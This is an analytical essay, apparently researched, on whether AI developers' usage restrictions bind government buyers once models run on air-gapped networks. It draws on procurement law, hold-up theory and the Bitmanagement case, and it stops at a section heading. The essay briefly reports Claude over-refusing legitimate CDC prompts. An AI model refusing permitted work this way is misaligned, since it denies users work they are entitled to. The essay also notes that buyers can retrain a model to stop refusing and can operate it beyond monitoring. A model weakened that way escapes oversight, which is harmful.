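# Can AI developers' usage restrictions survive after models are delivered to powerful buyers?

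## Usage restrictions and the ways a model is delivered

In early 2026 the US military was running Claude, Anthropic's large language model, on secret networks that Anthropic could not see into. Anthropic's terms forbade using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Whether such a ban binds a buyer that already has the model and has come to rely on it depends partly on the contract's wording and partly on what each side can do to the other.

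A usage restriction is a term in a licence or contract that forbids the buyer from using a product in certain ways. Such terms are common. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) gives examples of sellers barring the use of their technology in certain countries or industries, or by children. Restrictions on a general-purpose AI model are harder to draft because the same product can summarise a budget and sort intercepted messages, so the developer can set limits only by naming particular uses.

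### How a restriction gets into a contract

Most developers set out their restrictions in an acceptable-use policy, a standing list of forbidden uses that they attach to their contracts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids designing weapons, writing targeting software, "battlefield management," and tracking people's movements or communications without their consent. Read literally, the policy would rule out much of what a defense ministry wants from a model, so Anthropic reserves the right to write different terms for governments where it judges the safeguards adequate.

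Anthropic has relaxed some of its restrictions for government customers. Its *Expanding access to Claude for government* describes exceptions that let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis, while its other restrictions stay in place. By January 2026 the terms for Pentagon work also permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare stayed in place throughout. So the restrictions a government agrees to are usually those left from a longer list after some negotiation.

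Developers usually attach the list by reference. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers who use Claude through Google's cloud make compliance with the policy a condition of use and allow Anthropic to update the policy later. Customers must also make reasonable efforts to keep their own users within it. In government work, there is often another company between the developer and the user, so the party that agreed to the policy may not be the one using the model. US agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through Palantir, a defense software company, as the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling* records, and the Pentagon's platform partners agreed to the usage policy.

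A US agency's room to change these terms depends on how it buys. Jessica Tillipman, a scholar of procurement law, describes the routes in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*. When an agency buys a commercial product under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the starting point is the vendor's standard terms, including its acceptable-use policy. An agency that adds AI features to an existing software agreement inherits that agreement's terms. An agency that orders from the schedule of the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, gets the terms GSA negotiated and generally cannot override them. Under Part 15, an agency can negotiate much more, but the procurement takes longer.

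The government can also use "other transactions", which are prototype and research deals that fall outside the regulation and whose terms are whatever the parties agree. The Pentagon used these in July 2025 for agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Nothing in this body of law makes it improper for a supplier to restrict how the government uses its product. Tillipman writes, "Contractors restrict the government's use of their products all the time."

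Outsiders seldom get to read the resulting agreements. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that it took a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain some 400 pages of paperwork on the four agreements, and many of those pages were heavily redacted.

### "Any lawful use"

The main alternative is a contract standard that lets the buyer do anything the law permits, even if the developer's policy forbids it. Lawyers and officials call it "any lawful use" or "all lawful purposes". On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include it. The clause OpenAI published in *Our agreement with the Department of War* opens by permitting use "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law" and with the department's operational requirements and oversight protocols.

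A usage restriction lets the developer forbid uses that are legal. Under an "any lawful use" standard, the only limit is the law, usually as the buyer interprets it. Suppose an agency's lawyers conclude that it may use a model to assemble profiles of Americans from records it already holds. Anthropic's ban would still forbid this if it amounted to mass surveillance. Under "any lawful use", the lawyers' opinion would settle the matter unless someone persuaded a court otherwise. Anthropic said it wanted the ban because AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) concludes that OpenAI's deal "ultimately allows for any uses the government deems legal".

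The standard still has some effect. Tillipman notes in Washington Technology that OpenAI could hardly sue over a stranger's constitutional rights. But if the contract repeats the law, an illegal use is also a breach of contract, and OpenAI has said that it could then terminate. A contract can also hold the buyer to the law as it stood at signing. OpenAI maintains that its agreement does this for surveillance and autonomous weapons. If so, the clause would become a real restriction if the law were later loosened. The published text offers limited support for this reading. It cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons by its January 2023 date, but the language that would settle the question is not public.

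The argument for leaving the limit to the law is a serious one. Hegseth told Anthropic that no vendor would hold a veto over his department, and some of the Pentagon's critics are also uneasy about corporate limits. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that it was worrying to see private corporations decide matters of warfare that should be left to the state. The argument is strong against a supplier that wants to approve each operation, but it seems weaker against a limit the supplier states in advance, since a government that dislikes the limit can buy from someone else.

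### Four forms of delivery

The wording of a usage restriction matters less when the developer can neither see nor stop the use. Whether the developer can do either depends on where the model runs. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run it. Developers give buyers different degrees of access to this file.

| Form of delivery | Who sees the use | Who can stop it | Who supplies updates | What the buyer keeps afterwards |
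|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Developer and buyer | Developer | Developer | Past outputs and its own software, but no model |
| Copy in a commercial government cloud | Buyer; the developer may see only volumes | Cloud company, at the developer's demand | Developer, through the cloud company | Past outputs and its own software, but no model |
| Copy on an air-gapped network | Buyer and its contractors | Buyer and its contractors | Developer ships a new model; the buyer tests and installs it | A working copy, until the buyer or a contractor deletes it |
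| Weights handed over outright | Buyer | Buyer, unless a court steps in | Buyer, by retraining, or the developer with a new release | The model itself |

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can enforce its usage policy. Anthropic, for example, has a team that monitors for violations, real-time safeguards that block some outputs, and the right to throttle, suspend or end a customer's access.

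In the cloud form, a third company stands between the developer and the customer. Microsoft's *Unlock new insights with Azure OpenAI Service for government*, for instance, explains how Microsoft lets customers of its government cloud use OpenAI's models. The 2024 terms for Claude on Google's cloud, written for ordinary commercial customers, show how the two companies can divide the controls. Anthropic receives data on how much a customer uses the model but not the prompts or the answers. It may ask the customer to explain its use, and it may require Google to suspend access, but only if it reasonably believes that the customer has broken the policy. Suing for damages would be a poor substitute for suspension, because the same terms exclude most indirect losses and cap what either side owes the other, with some exceptions, at twelve months' fees.

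In May 2024, Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection, for US intelligence agencies. A Microsoft executive told reporters it was the first major language model to run fully cut off from the internet, according to Fortune (2024). By January 2025, the US government had authorised Microsoft's OpenAI service for its Top Secret cloud, according to Microsoft (2025).

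The litigation over Claude provides the best description of what a developer loses in this form of delivery. The version for national security customers includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores or the prompts. Anthropic also cannot alter the model or shut it down. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit".

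After delivery, the buyer still needs the developer only for updates. A deployed Claude model does not change, and Anthropic cannot patch it. It has to train a replacement, which the cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it. In an April 2026 order reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington said that the Pentagon relies on Anthropic for regular updates. Anthropic could stop sending them, but the pressure would build slowly, because the old model would keep working as it became outdated. The Pentagon's own chief information officer ordered Claude removed within 180 days when the department broke with Anthropic in March 2026. If the Pentagon had chosen to keep its copy, Anthropic could have gone to court, but it had no way to turn the model off.

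Some limits remain in the model after delivery. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and those refusals work on an air-gapped network as they do anywhere else. They are imprecise because they depend on the prompt, which often doesn't show what the answer is for. In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused legitimate prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Buyers can also negotiate over refusals. The Intercept obtained a contract document in which the Pentagon sought OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", though OpenAI says it rejected the phrase, and both parties deny that it is in force.

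A developer that hands over a model's weights outright can enforce its usage restrictions only by legal action under the licence. The buyer can copy the file, run it on its own machines and retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. The same is true of anyone who downloads an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, and of a government that buys the weights privately. Supplying an air-gapped copy differs less from handing over the weights outright than the table suggests. The main difference is that a contractor or cloud company hosts the air-gapped copy, and that company has its own agreements with the developer and some reason to honour them.

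A developer can restrict use by choosing how to deliver a model. OpenAI says its Pentagon deployment is cloud-only and that OpenAI itself runs the safety stack (the filters, monitors and trained refusals around and inside a model). It keeps its models off "edge devices", meaning hardware in the field, because someone might use them there in autonomous weapons. By this account, OpenAI has extended the controls it uses on its own servers to a classified setting.

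### How restrictions fail

A buyer can break a restriction without the developer finding out. On an air-gapped network, no technical barrier prevents this. The breach also need not be official policy, since a single office could misuse a model without the leadership knowing. According to OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, serves 3 million civilian and military personnel. To learn of a breach, the developer has to rely on leaks, reporters and contractors who talk. Even asking is risky. After an Anthropic executive spoke to a Pentagon software vendor about Claude's role in one operation, a senior official cited the episode as a sign of the company's hostility.

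A buyer may also break a restriction openly and face no consequences, even when the developer knows, because the developer may decide that enforcement isn't worthwhile. Suspending a service during a military operation could lead to deaths and lose the developer a customer. If damages are capped at a year's fees, a lawsuit may not be worth the dispute. On an air-gapped network, the developer can terminate the licence, but the model keeps running.

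The buyer can also make the developer remove the restriction, so that there is nothing to breach. The Pentagon attempted this from autumn 2025, when it told Anthropic to replace all its usage restrictions with "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to give up two. Perfect monitoring and a working off-switch do not by themselves prevent this outcome, because it depends on bargaining power. Economists who study hold-up have shown how that power can shift once one side has committed itself.

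The Pentagon's effort is also evidence that unenforceable terms matter. Anthropic could not have detected a violation of either ban, yet the department fought for months to remove them, and in an internal memorandum it treated terms that "would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law" as adding to the security risk. Perhaps its lawyers and contractors would have obeyed the terms without enforcement, or the department may equally have objected on principle.

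### What sets governments apart

Any large customer can threaten to take its money elsewhere, but a government also makes and enforces the law. Under an "any lawful use" term, it therefore helps write its own limits. The Pentagon, for example, can revise its own directive on autonomous weapons. A government can also use secrecy rules to decide who may learn how it uses a product, and it can punish a supplier in ways that are not in the contract and that a private customer could not. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, which shuts it out of covered contracts. He also warned that he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions.

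A supplier can, however, ask one branch of government for protection from another. Anthropic did so, with mixed results, after Hegseth designated the company under two different laws. A federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation in August 2026 as unlawful retaliation, but the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Washington court had declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October. The case was still open in November.

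## Why bargaining power shifts after delivery

Before a government signs a contract for an AI model, it can choose among several developers, and each developer can sell to someone else. A year after signing, both have fewer choices. The government has tested the model for security, written software around it and trained staff to use it. The developer may have built a classified version that no other customer wants. Economists call such spending a relationship-specific investment, because it is worth much less if the two parties stop working together.

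Either side can then exploit the other's sunk investment. In this problem, known as hold-up, one party waits until the other has invested, then demands better terms than those they signed. In textbook cases, the demand is for money. A government that wants a usage restriction removed is demanding permission instead, but its power also comes from the developer's sunk investment.

### Hold-up by either side

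Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978) give the example of a printing press in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*. A publisher leases the press for $5,500 a day. The owner breaks even, spending $1,500 a day to run the press and $4,000 a day to pay for it. A rival publisher would pay at most $3,500 a day for the press where it stands. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can claim that business is bad and offer a little over $3,500. The owner is better off accepting, so the publisher gains almost $2,000 a day. Without the rival, the publisher could gain almost $3,000 a day, because the owner could only move the press, which would earn the equivalent of $1,000 a day after running costs.

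The press owner also has leverage, because a newspaper loses money every night it cannot print. The owner can invent breakdowns or maintenance bills and ask for more than $5,500, and the publisher would struggle to prove the deceit in court. Even an open threat to remove the press can work, although it is illegal and a judge may forbid it, because the newspaper loses money in the meantime. Klein and colleagues suggest this may be why newspapers generally own their presses, while book publishers, who can tolerate delays, generally don't. An army that relies on a model during an operation is as vulnerable to interruption as the newspaper.

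Neither side needs to start with a monopoly. Many firms may compete to supply the press, and the problem arises only after one of them has installed it. Oliver Williamson, another economist, emphasised the same danger in books published in 1975 and 1985. As Halonen-Akatwijuka (2016) summarises him, an investor who fears expropriation in later bargaining may invest only if both sides of the deal belong to one firm. A government could follow that advice by training its own models, but one that licenses Claude or GPT is buying on the market and accepting the risks of doing so.

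Hold-up does damage even if nobody attempts it, because people who expect it invest less. In an invented example, suppose that spending i on a project creates value of 20√i, so each extra unit of spending adds less than the one before. An investor who keeps all the value maximises 20√i − i by spending 100, which creates value of 200 and leaves a gain of 100.

Now suppose the value exists only if another party cooperates, and the investor expects to split it equally in bargaining after spending the money. The investor then maximises 10√i − i and spends only 25, which creates value of 100. Each party takes 50, which leaves the investor with 25 after costs and the other party, which spent nothing, with the full 50. Although neither has cheated, together they gain 75 instead of the 100 they could have gained.

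The result depends on the investor's outside option, meaning what it gets if bargaining fails. If half the value would survive a break-up, the investor is guaranteed that half and bargains only over the rest. It ends up with three quarters of the value and invests about 56.

If a government fears its supplier, it will build less around any one model or pay for a backup. *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart's Nobel lecture (2017), describes a power plant that would save on transport by sitting next to a coal mine, but may instead locate at an equal distance from several mines so that no single owner can dictate terms. The Pentagon's agreements with four AI developers in July 2025 had much the same effect, whatever the motive.

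Having several suppliers does not make it easy to switch between them. In *Going Headless?*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) study firms whose specialised AI products work through other companies' general-purpose agents. They argue that open technical standards let these firms move the connection to another agent, but that a firm which has tuned its product to one agent's behaviour stays exposed to the company behind it. Similarly, a government that replaces a supplier loses money, time and capability, including some of the value of its tests, its prompts and its staff's experience. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Claude, which gives some idea of the time involved.

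The developer also has reasons for caution. Raymond Vernon, an economist who studied multinational companies in the 1960s and 1970s, described the "obsolescing bargain". A government that wants a mine offers generous terms while the mining company can still go elsewhere. Once the company has dug the mine, it can't take it away, and the government raises taxes, rewrites the concession or seizes the site. Klein and colleagues remark in a footnote that the relevance of hold-up to investment in politically unstable countries is "painfully obvious".

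A developer that has built and delivered a classified model is similarly exposed. But while a finished mine produces ore without any new invention from the company, a government that wants next year's model still needs the developer. Each new release partly restores the developer's bargaining position, as long as its models remain better than its rivals'.

### Who decides when the contract is silent

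A contract could prevent hold-up if it specified what each side must do in every situation, but real contracts are incomplete. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked who decides in situations the contract doesn't cover. Their simplest example is a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies of a book and then learns that another print run would be profitable. If the contract doesn't provide for one, the owner of the press decides whether to print more. Grossman and Hart call this power a residual right of control and define ownership as the purchase of such rights.

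Contracts for AI models have gaps of this kind. Suppose a contract forbids lethal autonomous weapons, and the buyer wants a model to pick targets that an officer approves in a few seconds each. The wording may not settle whether this counts as autonomous. If the contract incorporates an acceptable-use policy that the developer may interpret and update, the developer holds the residual right to decide. The buyer's lawyers decide if the contract allows "any lawful use", because that wording gives the buyer the residual right.

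In Grossman and Hart's model, the parties make an efficient decision once they have invested, whoever holds the right, because both know the facts and can renegotiate freely. A profitable print run therefore goes ahead, and ownership determines how they divide the gain. A printer who can refuse gets a larger share and so has more reason to invest beforehand, while the publisher has less. Moving a residual right from one party to the other therefore weakens the first party's incentive to invest, even when the move is worthwhile overall. If governments insist on holding every such right, developers will probably invest less in products that only governments buy.

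Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, narrowed ownership to the power to exclude others from an asset. They imagine a chef who can spend 100 to learn a cuisine that a tycoon aboard a yacht would value at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef must later bargain with both the skipper and the tycoon. A three-way split would give the chef only 80, so the chef doesn't learn the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef and the tycoon can replace the skipper and split the 240 between them. The chef then expects 120 and learns the cuisine.

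By this definition, delivering a model to an air-gapped network transfers much of its ownership to the buyer, whatever the licence terms, because the developer can no longer shut the buyer out. As in the yacht example, an intermediary that can block access, such as a cloud company or contractor, may claim a share of the proceeds, which reduces what the developer can expect to earn from custom work.

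The parties can also make the right conditional. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models a dispute over whether an online platform may block AI agents that its users have authorised to act for them. If the platform has an unrestricted veto, it can threaten to exclude users and agent makers after they have invested, so they invest too little. If users have an unrestricted right to use agents, careless agents can harm the platform and third parties. Zhang and Xu propose certification, under which the platform must admit an agent that meets verifiable standards and may refuse one that doesn't. Their simulations illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates from real disputes.

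A developer and a government could make a similar agreement, in which the developer must keep supplying the model as long as the government passes audits. This would ease the government's fear of a sudden cut-off while preserving the restriction. It would require an auditor both sides trust, and the government would decide whether to allow an auditor onto a classified network.

### Two tests for a usage restriction

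Two simple inequalities illustrate how this reasoning applies to usage restrictions. They are not taken from the works above, and their numbers are invented.

The deterrence condition is about the buyer, which obeys a restriction if

p × L ≥ v

Here v is the value of the forbidden use to the buyer, p is the chance that the developer detects it, and L is the loss the developer can then impose. Most of L is the buyer's switching cost, because the developer's main sanction is to stop supplying. L also includes any damages a court would award.

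The credibility condition is about the developer, which enforces a restriction only if

H > r + G

H is the harm the developer avoids by enforcing the ban, including damage to its reputation, the departure of unhappy staff, and whatever importance its leaders attach to the ban itself. The developer loses revenue r by enforcing, and G is its loss from any retaliation by the buyer.

If a forbidden use is worth 40 to the buyer, p = 0.8 and L = 100, the buyer obeys because its expected loss of 80 exceeds the gain of 40. The developer's threat is believable because enforcing would avoid harm of 50 and lose revenue of 20, with no retaliation. The table changes one number at a time.

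| Change | Deterrence | Credibility | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 against 40: holds | 50 against 20: holds | The buyer obeys |
| A second supplier cuts L to 30 | 24 against 40: fails | 50 against 20: holds | The buyer breaks the restriction and changes supplier if the developer cuts it off |
| An air-gapped copy cuts p to 0.1 | 10 against 40: fails | 50 against 20: holds | The buyer breaks the restriction and the developer probably never learns of it |
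| Retaliation raises G to 200 | 80 against 40: holds only if the buyer expects enforcement | 50 against 220: fails | The developer learns of the breach and does nothing |

Better monitoring would not help the developer that faces a rival, because the buyer would expect to lose only 30 even if the developer detected every breach. The developer needs L to be at least 50 when p is 0.8, and the surest way to achieve that is for the rival to impose the same restriction. A buyer that changed supplier would then still lack permission for the use. Developers therefore have a reason to want common limits, and a buyer has a reason to look for the one supplier that will not adopt them.

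With the air-gapped copy, the developer would have to impose a loss of 400 to deter a use worth 40. Damages are unlikely to come close to that. If the revenue of 20 is a year's fees, a cap like the one in the commercial terms for Claude on Google's cloud would generally limit damages to 20. An air gap usually reduces L as well, since the model keeps running after the developer terminates the licence, but the table leaves this out so that only one number changes at a time. Someone inside the buyer's organisation who is willing to report a breach could matter more than any contractual remedy, because at L = 100 the restriction holds again once p reaches 0.4.

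In this example, retaliation of 30, far less than 200, is enough to stop the developer from enforcing. But the buyer has to guess how the developer will react. If the buyer thinks there is a probability q that the developer will enforce after detecting a breach, its expected loss is 80q, and it obeys as long as q is at least one half. So a developer with a reputation for stubbornness can deter a buyer even when enforcement would, by the developer's own estimate, leave it worse off.

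In real contracts, L, r and G rise together, so a developer can lose its leverage because its product has become indispensable. As a government comes to depend on a model, it has more to lose from a suspension, which raises L. It has probably also become a bigger customer, which raises r, and it has more reason to punish a supplier that threatens to cut it off, which raises G. Suppose growing dependence doubles L to 200 and raises r from 20 to 60. A suspension would now hurt the buyer twice as much, but the developer would have to give up 60 to avoid harm of 50, so it will not act.

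The deterrence condition also treats the buyer as a single decision-maker. But one office may break a restriction that the ministry's leadership would keep, because the office gets the whole benefit while the ministry bears the loss.

### Buying permission

A buyer can ask the developer to allow a forbidden use instead of going ahead without permission. Suppose the developer can enforce the restriction, and the use would do the developer 50 in harm. If the use is worth 40 to the buyer, no payment would leave both better off, so the use stays forbidden. If it is worth 60, any payment between 50 and 60 leaves both better off, and the developer waives the restriction.

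Anthropic's exceptions for government customers partly fit this pattern, because it relaxed many of its limits and kept the two it cared about most. But its refusal to give up those two does not fit. A developer that will not sell a permission at any price behaves as if H were infinite. It passes the credibility test no matter how severe the retaliation is, and the buyer must obey, break the restriction or find another supplier.

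Under "any lawful use" the buyer holds the right, so the developer would have to pay to prevent a use, and would offer up to 50. A buyer who values the use at 40 would accept between 40 and 50 to abstain, while a buyer who values it at 60 would go ahead. The uses that take place would be the same as when the developer held the right, and only the payments would differ. Ronald Coase made this result famous in 1960, and it holds as long as bargaining costs nothing and both sides can see what they are getting.

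Neither assumption is safe for a classified system. A developer that paid a government to abstain from a use could not check that the government had abstained. A government could also propose uses it hardly wanted so that it could collect payment for dropping them. More probably, neither side would pay the other, and the use worth 40 would go ahead even though it did harm of 50. In practice, who holds the residual right therefore affects how the buyer uses the model as well as who pays.

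The results are worse when the harm falls on outsiders. Suppose a surveillance programme is worth 40 to the buyer and does harm of 50, of which the developer bears 10 and the people under surveillance bear 40. If the buyer pays the developer 25 for permission, each gains 15, while the people under surveillance lose 40 and have no part in the negotiation. If the buyer proceeds without asking, the developer has little reason to enforce the restriction, because it would give up revenue of 20 to avoid harm of 10. A usage restriction protects outsiders only to the extent that the developer cares about them, or that staff, customers or courts would penalise it for failing to protect them.

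### When the buyer is a government

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) uses the theory of incomplete contracts to ask when a state should hire a contractor to provide public services and when it should do the work itself. In the paper's model, a contractor can make two kinds of change that the contract doesn't cover. It can cut costs without asking anyone, because it controls the prison or hospital, and it ignores the damage to quality. It can also make improvements, but it has to negotiate with the government to be paid for them, and the two split the gain equally. Prisoners bear the consequences when a prison company saves money on cheap guards, much as the people under surveillance do when a developer sells permission for it.

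"The Proper Scope of Government" concludes that private firms should make weapons, because a government can specify in a contract how a weapon must perform and private firms have stronger reasons to innovate. It concludes that the government should conduct foreign policy itself, because a state changes its policies in ways that no contract can anticipate, and a private contractor could demand payment for each change. Private armed forces would be even more dangerous, since their owner could withhold weapons in an emergency until the government paid.

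A government can test how well a military AI model performs before buying it, as it can with a missile. But if the developer interprets its own usage restrictions as events unfold, the government may have to negotiate for permission to use the model during a crisis.

This is probably the theory's best support for "any lawful use". But a short list of precisely worded bans gives the developer much less to bargain with, because the government knows at signing which tasks it will have to do by other means.

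Hart and colleagues also describe a case in which the government was trying to enforce the terms. ESMOR, a private company, ran a detention centre in New Jersey for the US immigration service. The service found that ESMOR had not met the contract's training requirements and had told its guards not to share information with immigration officials who worked on the premises. The service did less than it could have to enforce the contract, and in June 1995 a riot broke out. A developer that cannot see into a classified network can expect more difficulty enforcing its terms than the immigration service had with its own officials in the building.

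A government's powers outside the contract also change the credibility condition. When a private customer retaliates, the developer mostly loses that customer's business, which is already included in r, but when a government retaliates, G can exceed the contract's total value.

### Agreements that enforce themselves

Many businesses keep promises that no court would enforce, because they want to go on dealing with each other. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, call these informal agreements relational contracts. They note that even a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers had important gaps that informal agreements filled. Such an agreement is self-enforcing if the long-run relationship is worth more to each party than the short-run gain from breaking the agreement.

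Suppose a government would gain 40 today by breaking an informal promise about how it uses a model, but would lose a relationship with the developer worth 5 a year, starting next year. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, 5 a year for ever is worth 50 today, so the government keeps its promise. At 15 per cent it is worth about 33, so the government breaks it. The officials who decide for a government often don't stay in office long. An official who expects to leave in two years, and who cares only about that period, values the relationship at about 9 even at 10 per cent, and so would break the promise.

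Ownership also affects the temptation to break a promise. In Baker and colleagues' model, a supplier makes a good and the buyer promises a bonus if it is valuable. If the buyer owns the asset that produces the good, the buyer also owns the good and can keep it without paying the bonus. If the supplier owns the asset, a buyer that refuses the bonus can get the good only by paying at least what it would fetch elsewhere. A developer that runs its model on its own servers has similar recourse against a buyer that breaks a promise, but it has much less after handing over a copy.

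They also find that a relational contract can collapse when dealing without any informal agreement is a tolerable fallback, because a party that breaks its word then has less to lose. A rival developer gives a government such a fallback, so this is another way competition among suppliers weakens restrictions.

One advantage of relational contracts over formal ones is that they can depend on things both parties can see but cannot prove to a judge. For example, a developer might notice an odd pattern of use on its own servers and raise it privately with the customer. The developer loses this advantage when its model runs on an air-gapped network, because it can't reward or punish behaviour it doesn't see.

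### Whether a cleverer contract would help

The theory has a well-known weakness. Economists usually explained incomplete contracts by the difficulty of foreseeing or describing future events. In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, Maskin and Tirole (1999) argue that this difficulty need not matter. If the parties can forecast the possible payoffs and their probabilities, they can write a contract that does as well as one describing every event, by including a procedure that gives them reason to reveal the facts later.

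Hart explains one such procedure with a coal mine. The mine's manager states the cost of supplying the coal, and the power plant may accept the figure or challenge it with a lower one. If the plant challenges, the manager pays a large fine to a third party and then receives an offer to supply at a price halfway between the two figures. Suppose the true cost is 10, the manager claims 16, and the plant challenges with 10. The offer is then 13. The manager would profit by accepting, but accepting would reveal the lie, and the plant would collect the fine. If the cost really were 16, the manager would refuse to sell at 13, and the plant would pay a fine for a false challenge. The manager can foresee all this and so tells the truth from the start.

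A contract for an AI model could in principle include a similar procedure. The parties might not foresee a particular military use, but they could foresee how much some new use might be worth to the buyer and how much it might harm the developer. The procedure would make them reveal both amounts when such a use arose, and would permit the use if its value to the buyer exceeded the harm to the developer.

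Maskin and Tirole's result requires that the parties either can commit themselves not to renegotiate or are risk-averse. Maskin (2002), in *On Indescribable Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, restates the case for risk-averse parties, for whom the result survives renegotiation. Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) with a model that restores the original theory. Hart later wrote that this model assumes that both parties are risk-neutral, that no third party can take part, and that the two can always renegotiate. He admitted that he was not very comfortable with these assumptions. He also knew of no real contract that used a procedure like Maskin and Tirole's, eighteen years after they published it. According to VoxEU, their argument led him to change his research agenda.

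The objection misses the main difficulty with usage restrictions. The coal procedure works because the power plant knows the mine's true cost and lacks only a way to prove it. A developer whose model runs on an air-gapped network doesn't know what the buyer is doing, so it has nothing to challenge. Anthropic had also foreseen both of the uses in its dispute with the Pentagon and named them in its terms. A more complete contract would have settled some borderline cases, but it would not have let Anthropic see violations or protected it from pressure to drop the terms.

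Hart and Moore gave a different reply in 2008, which Hart sets out in his lecture. They dropped the assumption that people are fully rational and argued that a contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. On this view, someone who feels cheated will "shade", meaning they do what the contract literally requires but hold back in ways no court could punish. Elaborate procedures then become less attractive, because the losing side resents the outcome and shades.

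Hart illustrates the idea with a buyer who values a product at 20 and a seller whose cost is usually 10 and occasionally 16. A flexible contract lets the buyer choose any price from 10 to 16. When the cost is 10, the buyer pays 10, and the seller, who could have had 16, feels short-changed by 6. If each unit of grievance reduces the product's value to the buyer by half a unit through lower quality, the buyer loses 3. A contract with a fixed price of 10 avoids the grievance, but the two cannot trade when the cost is 16. With these numbers, the fixed price is better for the buyer if the chance of a high cost is below about 43 per cent.

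Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested this in a laboratory, with students as buyers and sellers. Shading cost the seller a little and the buyer a lot, so fully rational sellers would never have shaded and buyers would always have chosen the flexible contract. But buyers chose the fixed price a significant share of the time and earned more from it. Sellers often shaded under the flexible contract. They seldom did under the fixed price, apparently because they had accepted it in open competition, even though it left them with almost nothing.

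If officials and executives behave like these students, fixed bans agreed on while several developers are competing should cause less resentment than a clause that lets one side decide later. An aggrieved developer could shade its performance in many ways, such as sending its best engineers to other customers. The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic fits this prediction poorly, because the two bans had been in the terms throughout and the department still came to resent them. One difference is that the buyer who chose a contract in the experiment also had to trade under it, whereas the Pentagon's contractors, rather than the Pentagon itself, had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy.

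## What US law gives a supplier when the government exceeds its licence

The worked example used an invented number for L, the loss a developer can impose on a buyer that breaks a restriction. When the buyer is the US government and the developer can't switch its product off, L depends largely on what a court will award. The closest precedents involve ordinary software that the government copied far more widely than its licence allowed.

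### The Navy's 3D viewer

Bitmanagement, a small German company, sold BS Contact Geo, a program for viewing three-dimensional scenes. The US Navy wanted it for a virtual-reality platform that let engineers look around naval bases. The Federal Circuit's opinion in *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2021) lists three purchases through a reseller, Planet 9: one copy in 2006 for $990, 100 in 2008 for $30,000 and 18 in 2012 for $5,490.

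Bitmanagement normally controlled copying by requiring customers to request a key that worked on only one computer. The Navy could not allow that on its secure intranet, so the company supplied keys that worked on any machine, and later an installer that could put the program on many computers at once. To replace the control Bitmanagement had given up, the two agreed in 2011 that the Navy would install the program widely and use Flexera, a licence-tracking tool on the Navy's own servers, to cap the number of people running it at the same time. The counts would also show how many more licences the Navy ought to buy.

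The Navy began the installation in July 2013 and made 429,604 copies on its main network. Each copy consisted of a desktop program and a browser plug-in, and Flexera never tracked the plug-in. In 2015 the Navy stopped tracking the desktop program too, according to the Court of Federal Claims' *Bitmanagement Software GmbH v. United States* (2022). Bitmanagement sued in July 2016, and the Navy removed the program that September.

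The Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the United States, at first ruled for the Navy, finding that Bitmanagement's emails and conduct had given the Navy implied permission to copy the program across its network. In February 2021 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court above it, accepted that finding but held the Navy liable because the permission depended on the tracking.

The decision depended on the difference between a covenant and a condition. A covenant is a promise, and a licensee that breaks one may owe damages for breach of contract but keeps its licence. A condition limits the licence itself, so a licensee that ignores it is copying without permission, which is infringement. Courts presume that a term is a covenant unless the parties clearly meant otherwise. The Federal Circuit made a rare exception and treated the tracking requirement as a condition, because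 it saw no other reason Bitmanagement would allow mass copying free of charge.

Bitmanagement needed that ruling because it had brought no contract claim, and its written agreements were with Planet 9, not the Navy. An AI developer whose model reaches an agency through a contractor, as Claude did through Palantir, could be in the same position. *Five Lessons to Prevent Government Abuse of Commercial Software Licenses*, a guide for suppliers, therefore advises writing restrictions as conditions.

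### From $155 million to $154,400

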